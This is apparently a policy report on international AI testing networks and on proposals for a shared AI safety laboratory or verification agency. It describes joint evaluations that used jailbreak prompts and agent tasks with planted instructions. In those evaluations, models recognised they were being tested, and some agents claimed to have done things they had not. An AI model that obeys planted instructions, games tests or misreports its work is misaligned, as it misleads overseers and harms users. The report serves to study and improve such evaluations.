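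American politics probably influenced the network's new name too. The US member began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its mission statement refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems". It would have fit awkwardly in a network of "safety institutes". The network's narrower focus on measurement gave the Americans a reason to stay, and NIST hosted the San Diego meeting.

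### The pilot

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The members used all three mainly to learn how to test together, and the scores matter less than the reasons they differed.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | English, with 14 languages in one test | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Comparison with known answers |
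| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten | Harmful requests; cybersecurity (Mistral only) | For harmful requests, one AI judge and human annotators |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity | Nine for fraud and data leaks | Multi-step tasks with tools | For fraud and data leaks, two AI judges and human annotators |

In a pilot test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.4% for the United States, 94.8% for Britain and 89.9% for Singapore. The American and Singaporean scores differed most, even though both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. When the teams shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together, they traced the differences to token limits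 and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

This is good evidence for joint testing, because an institute working alone might well have published the wrong figure. However, the teams could see each other's scores while they looked for errors. A measurement laboratory would avoid this, because people tend to stop looking once their results agree. The members discussed registering the method before testing as a remedy.

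For the reading test, the three teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and scored 82.7, with a margin of 0.3. The British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3, with a margin of 0.4. If those margins are standard uncertainties, chance would explain a gap of about 1 point, but the gap was 9.4. The margins account for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for the choice of prompt, which mattered far more. If a laboratory that measures mass left out its largest source of error, other laboratories would soon point out the omission.

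### Ten languages and an AI judge

The February 2025 exercise was much larger. Members translated or checked harmful requests in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The requests concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then checked its decisions.

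*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results without revealing which model was which. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

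The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful help. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the rest told the user how to go ahead.

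Local knowledge also exposed faults in the test prompts. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired. A central laboratory could hire Cantonese speakers but might not think to check the prompts against Canadian law.

The main results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators, so some of the disagreement between the judge and the annotators may be human error. Vij and colleagues mention that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

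The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks. Applying a lesson from the pilot, the members agreed on prompts before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this sped up the review.

### Testing agents

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending an email or running a program. It can do harm without writing anything harmful, so a tester has to look at the steps it took as well as its final answer.

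*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which the agent would come across a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind, used only to test for data leaks, was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

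The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools, so these poor scores do not measure dangerous behaviour alone. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. With 156 tasks and a pass rate around 40%, chance alone gives a margin of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

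Human annotators and two AI judges separately scored the full records of the agents' actions. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

The disagreements had two common causes. Sometimes a judge misinterpreted the task, as when both judges treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases a judge identified the task as malicious but passed an agent that started it and then stopped to ask a question, while the humans counted the first steps as a failure. A government that relied on such judges without human checks would usually overestimate agents' safety, and the error would be largest in some of the languages with the fewest other tests.

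The cybersecurity part of the exercise used two sets of puzzles in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. British, European and Australian teams changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, and raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened only one model's performance. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. One model solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one.

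Reading the records revealed faults that were not visible in the scores. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Error messages suggesting a fault in the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts. Some of these puzzles could still be solved another way, but the published success rates are probably too low. Anyone who uses the same puzzles can now correct for these faults.

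### Two institutes build the same test separately

In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed this up with a study of how agents handle sensitive information when nobody is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary office tasks, such as processing a refund or preparing for a new employee's first day.

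The 12 tasks covered five kinds of risk: an agent might fail to notice that information is sensitive, send it to the wrong people, break a stated policy, use more data than the job needs, or enter systems it should not access. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, with separate ones for doing the job correctly and for handling data safely. The teams made the criteria as factual as they could. For example, an AI judge would decide whether an email contained a particular kind of secret, such as an access key, rather than whether it contained "sensitive information".

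This design fixes a weakness of the earlier exercise. An agent that never manages to send an email cannot leak anything in it, so a combined score can make a useless agent look safe. Baek and colleagues left criteria out of the safety score when an agent met them only by failing at the task, and recorded how often this happened.

The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the agents, then built their own software and simulated workplaces. None of the three agents they tested was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents that finished a job had often looked at information they didn't need or sent it to someone who shouldn't have had it. Some also claimed to have done things they hadn't.

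This study is the closest the Network members have come to a comparison between measurement laboratories, because each side built its own test environment. But the environments differed by design, so a gap between their scores would not show which side had made an error. The study supports the broad finding, which does not depend on one team's software, better than it supports any exact figure.

### What the guidance tells a tester to do

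In July 2026 the members published their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test models for businesses or governments. A tester who follows it would do roughly this:

1. Write down why the test is happening and exactly what it should measure.
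2. Look through existing tests and choose one that fits. Read some of the questions, and reject a test that is so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks.
3. Decide on prompts, settings and scoring. The scoring must be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do.
4. Split the questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore with, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Do not look at the final set while making adjustments.
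5. Write the code in separate parts, and number each version.
6. Start with small runs. Keep complete logs, along with the model version, the company that hosted the model and every setting.
7. Read the logs for errors, for signs that the model has cheated (by searching for the answers online, for example) and for signs that it has recognised the test. Check an AI judge against human decisions on a sample. Report the uncertainty.

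Most of this is ordinary laboratory discipline, and much of it addresses problems that came up in the joint exercises. The fourth step is the hardest to follow with a small test. Setting aside 20% to 30% of the agent exercise's 156 tasks for the final score would have meant basing that score on 31 to 47 tasks. For a model that passes half of them, the margin of error would have been 14 to 18 percentage points either way. The guidance partly allows for this by calling the percentages a rule of thumb and noting that absolute numbers matter more.

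The guidance does not cover agents, red-teaming (in which testers attack a model's safeguards), propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps a person do something compared with, say, an internet search). It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results.

These areas matter most for severe risks. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know how much a model would help an amateur, known as uplift, and a multiple-choice score measures that only roughly. The American institute has drafted guidance on uplift by itself, and NIST has opened the draft to public comment until February 2027. Agents carried out the Hugging Face breach, and the Network's members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice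 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network took about 20 months from its first meeting to agree on guidance for the simplest kind of test, which suggests that guidance for the harder kinds will not come quickly.

### Where the comparison with metrology breaks down

AI testing has no fixed unit like the kilogram, which since 2019 has been defined in terms of a constant of nature. Laboratories still don't agree closely enough when they apply this definition, so they use a consensus value for now, but they share a fixed target. A score of 83% on a test of hacking skill, by contrast, is meaningful only relative to that test. When models get too good for the test, researchers replace it, and nobody can convert the old scores into new ones.

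Even a single score has a margin of error. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

An AI model can also change between one institute's test and the next, whereas a metal weight sent between laboratories stays almost exactly the same. Developers update their models, and two companies that host the same model may run it in ways that give it different abilities. Institutes can avoid much of this by sharing a fixed copy of a model whose weights are public, as in the pilot. They can't do this with most frontier models, because developers keep their weights private.

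The worst problem is that publishing a test can ruin it, because the questions can end up in a later model's training data and the model can memorise the answers. Measurement laboratories don't have this problem when they weigh a piece of metal, since weighing it does not affect what it will weigh next year. The Canadian institute therefore proposes keeping a large share of the questions secret, and suggests that the Network's members are well placed to hold them. That seems right, but everyone outside the group would then have to take the institutes' word for the results, whereas measurement laboratories earn trust by publishing nearly everything.

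Models can also recognise a test, as the UN panel warned, which is a problem that laboratories measuring mass do not face. Seah and colleagues found at least seven signs of this in the English tasks alone. In one case, an agent invented personal data for a fake identity and remarked that people should use "such simulations" responsibly.

The Network can use metrology's procedures but can't expect the same precision. It could realistically aim to show that several institutes testing a model separately reach the same broad conclusion about, for example, whether its safeguards work in Korean. Getting the institutes' scores to match within a point would be worth much less effort.

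### A voluntary group without China or a budget

Critics object that the Network is voluntary and that no developer or government has to act on its findings. The metrology arrangement is also voluntary. It was signed by national laboratories, is not a treaty, and has no penalties. It lasts because regulators and customers accept the laboratories' certificates, so if a country's laboratory dropped out, that country's exporters would find it harder to do business. The Network's members have no such arrangement for accepting each other's tests, which seems a bigger gap than the lack of legal force. They could start narrowly, for instance by agreeing to accept Japan's tests of safeguards in Japanese and Singapore's in Malay.

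A voluntary group is also exposed to changes of government. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the American institute's tasks included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping ensure American dominance of AI standards. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials. None of this has stopped the technical work, and the joint guidance openly builds on an American draft. But a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether a test method was based on evidence or on a trade strategy.

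China's absence is a harder objection to answer. China takes part in the metrology system alongside the United States, which shows that rivals can compare measurements, although comparing physical weights reveals few secrets. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Network's American institute says it wants to "counter authoritarian influence", which makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. Chinese researchers can still use the published guidance and could repeat any test of a public model if the test questions are available.

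In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests linking the institutes' work to the UN scientific panel. The link would give the panel some of the test evidence it lacks. It would also let scientists from China question the methods, since two of the panel's members are Chinese. But mutual trust in the results would require a Chinese institute and an American one to test the same model and compare findings, and the link would not bring that about.

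The Network also has no joint budget. At the first meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each donor pledged separately and kept control of its money. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, an aid agency that the US government closed the following year. Each institute contributes its own staff to the exercises.

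This is less of a handicap than it would be for a laboratory, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Measurement laboratories also pay for their own part in a comparison. But members of the metrology system pay dues for the Bureau that keeps the records, and the AI institutes could use a small fund to pay for native speakers to check the AI judges and for new test questions that have never been online, both of which they have repeatedly run short of.

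## The case for a shared research laboratory

The Network uses its joint exercises to measure how models behave, not to find ways to make them behave better. Some people therefore want governments to build a laboratory together, with its own compute and engineers and access to frontier models. Researchers from many countries could work there on the same problems for years.

### What a laboratory would add

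To test whether a new training method makes models more honest or only better at hiding their lies, a team could train 20 copies of a model, ten with the method and ten without, teach each copy a secret, and check which ones lie about it. If each copy cost €2 million to train, the computing alone would cost €40 million. Few universities could pay that, and a company with spare chips might prefer to train a product, but several governments could share the cost. Plenty of safety research is much cheaper, so this argument for a shared laboratory applies to only part of the field.

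A laboratory would also put scarce people in one place. An engineer who can keep a training run going on thousands of chips might help thirty projects at a large laboratory, while a small national institute would struggle to hire such a person or keep one busy. Ho and colleagues expect the laboratory's international standing to attract researchers who would not otherwise work on AI safety. They also expect information to flow faster once these people work side by side. (Some recruits would come from companies, which may need them more.)

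Independence from companies is probably the better argument. A developer mostly studies its own models, because its competitors won't hand over theirs. If it builds a program to detect lies from a model's internal activity, nobody can tell whether the program works on other developers' models. A laboratory that had agreements with five developers could test the program on models from all five and publish the error rates, and it would have no product to protect if the results were bad. But it would need the developers' goodwill to keep those agreements, which would give it a reason not to embarrass them.

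Ho and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish findings that matter for safety, so that any developer could use them. Members would own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join and pay. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes that an international body is better suited to research on AI risks than a national or local one. He envisions a cycle in which research leads to recommendations, regulators act on them, and regulation funds the next round of research. A regulator in Brazil, for example, may well find it easier to act on results that Brazilians helped produce.

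### How CERN works

Nearly everyone who proposes such a laboratory mentions CERN. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, as Seifert recounts in *All sounds good except when you look*. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952. Twelve signed a convention in 1953, which came into force in September 1954. By 2025 CERN had 25 member states.

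CERN's founders also had practical motives. According to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, they thought that Europe needed to master nuclear physics to recover economically and stay independent, and that no European country could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* adds that they put the laboratory in Switzerland for neutrality and international access.

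CERN's convention limits it to fundamental research and closely related work. The convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so a member state can't develop weapons there or keep the laboratory's discoveries from the other members.

Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income, on a scale that the council revises every three years. Votes do not follow the money. Germany pays about a fifth of the contributions and has one vote in the council, the same as Estonia, which pays well under 1%. Most decisions take a simple majority, while the budget and the scientific programme take two-thirds. The annual budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs, or €1.4 billion. Members commit to paying it year after year, so engineers can plan a machine that takes more than a decade to build. (Partners in the ITER fusion experiment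 and the International Space Station mostly contribute parts and services instead of cash.)

Scientists employed elsewhere do much of the physics at CERN. CERN's own staff of roughly 2,600 mainly build and run the accelerators, which bring beams of particles up to speed and collide them. Separate collaborations build the detectors that record the collisions and then analyse the data. The largest, ATLAS, has about 3,000 scientists who sign its papers, from more than 180 institutions in some 40 countries. Most of them work for universities or national laboratories, and their countries' governments paid for most of the detector.

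This arrangement has two advantages that matter for AI. First, countries can take part without becoming members. The United States is not a member, but it contributed $531 million to building CERN's main collider and its detectors, and American physicists form one of the largest national groups there. Second, the collaborations check each other's results. ATLAS and a rival collaboration, CMS, built detectors of different designs, looked for the Higgs boson separately, and both announced in 2012 that they had found a new particle.

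### What made CERN possible

CERN's members had little to lose by sharing results, because high-energy physics is basic science and a government that reads about a new particle gains no weapon or product. Some by-products were valuable, such as the World Wide Web, which CERN staff invented. But no member had joined in the hope of owning the Web, and in 1993 CERN released the software for anyone to use free of charge.

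Sharing AI safety research is riskier than sharing CERN's research. A method that locates the internal signal behind a model's refusals also lets anyone with the weights delete that signal, even though the study of model internals looks a lot like basic science. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon is close to a set of instructions. A safety laboratory therefore could not adopt CERN's publication rule unchanged. Someone would have to decide, result by result, what to withhold, and members would argue about those decisions, which CERN's members rarely have to do.

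CERN and an AI safety laboratory differ at least as much commercially. Companies did not sell particle collisions when CERN began and do not sell them now. Training methods that make an AI model more reliable also make it more useful, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A member state with a large AI industry would therefore want to know which of the laboratory's inventions its competitors could use.

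A shared AI laboratory would also differ from CERN in its equipment. Chatham House notes that CERN's members had to pool money and expertise to build its accelerators and detectors, and that no country could have worked at that scale alone. In AI, private companies have already built the large machines. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a shared laboratory would have to keep buying new equipment to stay useful, whereas CERN's main collider runs in a tunnel that engineers dug in the 1980s for its predecessor.

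Like CERN, a shared AI safety laboratory would need steady funding and teams that check each other's work. CERN's collaborations of visiting researchers may be a better template than the laboratory itself. University teams would propose experiments, a small permanent staff would run the computers and keep the models secure, and a second team would repeat the most important results on a different model. Countries that had not joined could still send researchers, as the United States does at CERN.

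### Different plans under one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva security institute GCSP. Since then people have used the name for different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a CERN for AI and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose.

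RAND's researchers propose using the five forces model to compare the concepts. The economist Michael Porter devised the model to help firms judge a market by its existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

In a rough application to a safety laboratory (not RAND's own rating), suppliers would be strong, since a few firms make the best chips and a few developers hold the models. The customers would include those same developers, who could ignore any safety method they found too costly. National institutes, company safety teams and ordinary research grants would be substitutes. Rivals and newcomers would hardly matter, because everyone would still get the solution if another laboratory found it first. They would matter a great deal to an international laboratory that sold models, since it would have to match the leading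 companies. The two kinds of laboratory would therefore fail for different reasons, even if both were called a CERN for AI.

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project is a safety laboratory in this sense. Stanford HAI's older *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) argues for a broader body, a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which would run an on-site laboratory and also help researchers in different countries work together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would both build and study advanced models. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, describes a closed facility for highly advanced and possibly dangerous systems. The most far-reaching proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* from the London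 AI company Conjecture, would give one facility a worldwide monopoly.

| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Site and security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse | At first risk-conscious actors such as the US and UK governments, developers and civil society; many more countries later | Site left open; staff see only the information they need, under controlled model access |
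| Multilateral AI Research Institute (Stanford HAI) | AI research in general, and links between researchers | The United States and partner countries | An established academic institution |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI and strengthen Europe's economy | EU and associated states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Sensitive work done in-house; lower membership tiers to protect technology |
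| Joint international laboratory (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Develop and study highly advanced AI under containment | Countries willing to coordinate closely | High containment, as for the deadliest pathogens |
| MAGIC (Conjecture) | Develop safe advanced AI and stop everyone else from developing it | States that accept a ban on such work elsewhere | One highly secure facility |

The proposals differ widely in budget as well as purpose. Ho and colleagues name no sum, while Petropoulos and colleagues put theirs at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is €10–12 billion a year, at least seven times what CERN spends. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* equates the total with a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about fourteen resident scholars on $12 million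 a year. They would develop concepts for governing AI, as researchers at RAND once did for nuclear deterrence, and would not need large computers.

#### The European plan

Under Petropoulos and colleagues' detailed plan, most of the institution's money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners. The institution would also earn income by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. The Centre for Future Generations' earlier report, *CERN for AI*, proposes one hub for staff and one to five for computers.

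Despite the name, the plan takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. Such agencies hire programme directors for a few years and give each a budget and a goal. A director picks the teams, moves money to the projects that are working and stops those that aren't. Because nobody knows which approach to safe AI will succeed, this structure suits the field better than CERN's slow consensus, which is designed for scientists who have to agree on one machine.

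The institution's directors would fund universities and companies to work in the open, while in-house teams would handle research that is too sensitive to share or needs close daily contact. A director might, for instance, pay five universities to look for ways of reading a model's internals, then bring the best method in-house and try it on a large model. A board of member representatives would protect the institution's mission, with advice from two expert boards. One would check that the research still served its goals, and the other would advise on scaling up and releasing models. Petropoulos and colleagues favour setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that the EU can create under its founding treaty.

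The plan's weakness is that it asks one institution both to make AI trustworthy and to help Europe catch up economically. An institution funded partly by licence fees has some of the same reasons as a company to release a model early and to keep a useful method to itself, which undercuts the argument from independence. The plan is also so expensive because it aims to compete at the frontier, even though much research on model internals can use older models.

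In January 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a developer with modest resources could still compete. That looks less likely now that even firms close to the frontier are struggling to keep up, as Leicht (2026) observes in *The Moonshot*.

Leicht nevertheless describes why governments might pay for a shared laboratory. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. It did so for domestic cybersecurity reasons, but other countries lost access as a side effect. A laboratory that had borrowed the model for its research could have lost access to it over a weekend.

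Several groups conclude that countries outside the United States and China should build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that such countries could win customers by making AI that businesses trust. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) takes the European aircraft maker as its model instead of CERN, and Airbus is the better comparison for a venture that has to sell something. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that members share the cost of looking for cheaper technical approaches. These are mainly plans for independence and growth, and any safety research would have to compete for chips with work toward those aims.

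#### The closed laboratory

Cass-Beggs and colleagues start instead from the worry that the research itself could cause a disaster. Their precedent is the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms and pressurised suits. They plan for leaks of sensitive information and for threats to global security that might emerge from the work. They also compare the joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

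A containment laboratory would be very different from CERN, where physicists from almost anywhere can visit and publish what they find. It would have to judge visitors and results mainly by what might leak. That caution seems justified for the most capable systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights without government help. A laboratory that held several developers' weights would be an even more attractive target. But closing the laboratory would give up much of the benefit of sharing it, because fewer researchers could work there and outsiders would find its results harder to check.

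### A laboratory with a monopoly

MAGIC would replace companies' work on advanced AI, rather than add research alongside it as a safety laboratory would. Its designers argue that nobody can make advanced AI safe while many developers race to build it, so governments should ban training above a set amount of compute everywhere except in one international facility. Researchers there would develop new designs that are safe from the start and find ways to limit existing systems.

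To compare the two ideas with invented numbers, suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If a safety laboratory publishes methods that halve the risk at every developer, the chance drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With a monopoly that is no more careful than today's developers, the chance is 2%, because only one developer is left. The monopoly might well be more careful, since it would have no competitors to beat.

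Suppose someone evades the ban and secretly trains a model with poor precautions and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%, which is higher than with no international project. On these numbers, the monopoly is safer than the safety laboratory only if the chance of a secret developer is below about 30%.

The case for MAGIC depends mostly on whether governments could detect and stop forbidden training, and very little on how good the laboratory is. A safety laboratory doesn't need that enforcement power. Four countries could start one next year, and if it failed, they would lose some money. MAGIC needs every country with enough chips to agree, and if its researchers made a serious mistake, no outside team would have a comparable model to help find it. CERN doesn't have this problem because it never required others to stop doing physics research.

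Other authors propose a less demanding central project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging the frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. He used to head policy research at OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to merge. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to back the world's best laboratory together, so that neither has to fear the other winning the race.

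The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments could set up something like CERN in time if AGI is close. He prefers to leave development with companies, under government rules and with shareholders from many countries. That would be faster. CERN took nearly five years from the first speech proposing it until its convention came into force, even though its founders did not have to buy out any companies.

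### What governments have paid for

By December 2026, governments had not opened an international safety laboratory of the kind that Ho and colleagues describe. The nearest in name is a European public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", which the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in February 2025. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) reported that it consisted of a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 of the latest chips each. By November 2026 the Commission was planning seven and trying to raise about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

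That is close to the sum Petropoulos and colleagues asked for, but a gigafactory gives companies and scientists a place to train models rather than employing a team of safety researchers on a common programme. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the initiative was normally for EU countries, which could exclude Switzerland, where CERN is based.

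Von der Leyen promised a total of €200 billion for AI. Warso (2026) reports in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the Commission assembled €50 billion of this, largely from existing programmes, and that private investors pledged the other €150 billion with conditions attached. Some of that private money might have been invested anyway.

The other European projects are real but mostly concern industry or science in general:

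| Project | What it does | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI factories | Give researchers and start-ups time on European supercomputers | 19 by April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* |
| RAISE | Coordinates AI resources for scientists through a virtual institute | Announced in October 2025, according to ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* |
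| EUROPA | Develops an open model with over 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages | Chosen by the Commission in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* |
| Joint industrial project of 19 EU states | Develops AI products and computing technology, with Germany coordinating | State-aid filings due from September 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun* |
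| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Would invest up to €50 billion in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies | Announced in November 2026, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) |

EUROPA could help safety research more than its sponsors claim. If the consortium releases the weights of a large model, anyone can study the model's internals without negotiating with a company. The 19 AI factories could supply computing time for this work if their operators set some aside.

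CERN has its own AI project, a model for physicists called Flare, but the project has no safety remit. CERN agreed in October 2026 to build Flare with the French company Mistral, and the model will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

Outside the EU, shared AI research has received more discussion than funding. In October 2026, Canada's AI minister called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that governments pool resources to strengthen safety research institutions and share testing facilities. This would be much smaller than CERN, but a few governments could begin with one shared computing cluster, an open model and a dozen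 visiting teams, and see whether researchers use the facilities before drafting a convention.

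## The case for a technical agency tied to standards and verification

Supporters of a technical agency argue that enforceable checks on AI are scarcer than ideas for making it safe, and that an international body should do the research those checks need. A shared laboratory might, for example, find a better way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment, but no developer would have to use it.

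Suppose governments agree that developers may test a model's hacking skills only on computers with no link to the internet. Someone has to define "no link", because engineers still need to bring software in and take results out. Inspectors then need a procedure for finding forgotten connections, practice in using it, and records of what the computers have done. Companies earn little by building tools to inspect themselves, and academics get little credit for writing checklists. An agency that employed inspectors would have a reason to build these tools, and its inspectors would soon report which ones didn't work.

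The agency would also set its research priorities by what inspectors need. But basic research on why models misbehave might then be put off, since no inspector would need it right away.

### Three appeals in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down together.

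This would take at least two kinds of measurement that don't exist in an agreed form. One would measure how much sooner a laboratory finishes a project because AI agents did the work. The other would let outsiders tell whether a company has slowed down or just moved the work to another data centre. In September the US government agreed voluntary safety measures with six companies, but that falls well short of an international effort to build such tools.

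The second appeal came from governments. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN on 21 September. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would, among other things, convene states when a model crosses a "capability threshold".

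Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Stubb would personally like a UN body modelled on the IAEA, but he left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre made the same comparison, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and encouraged experts from AI companies and national institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*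 (2026).

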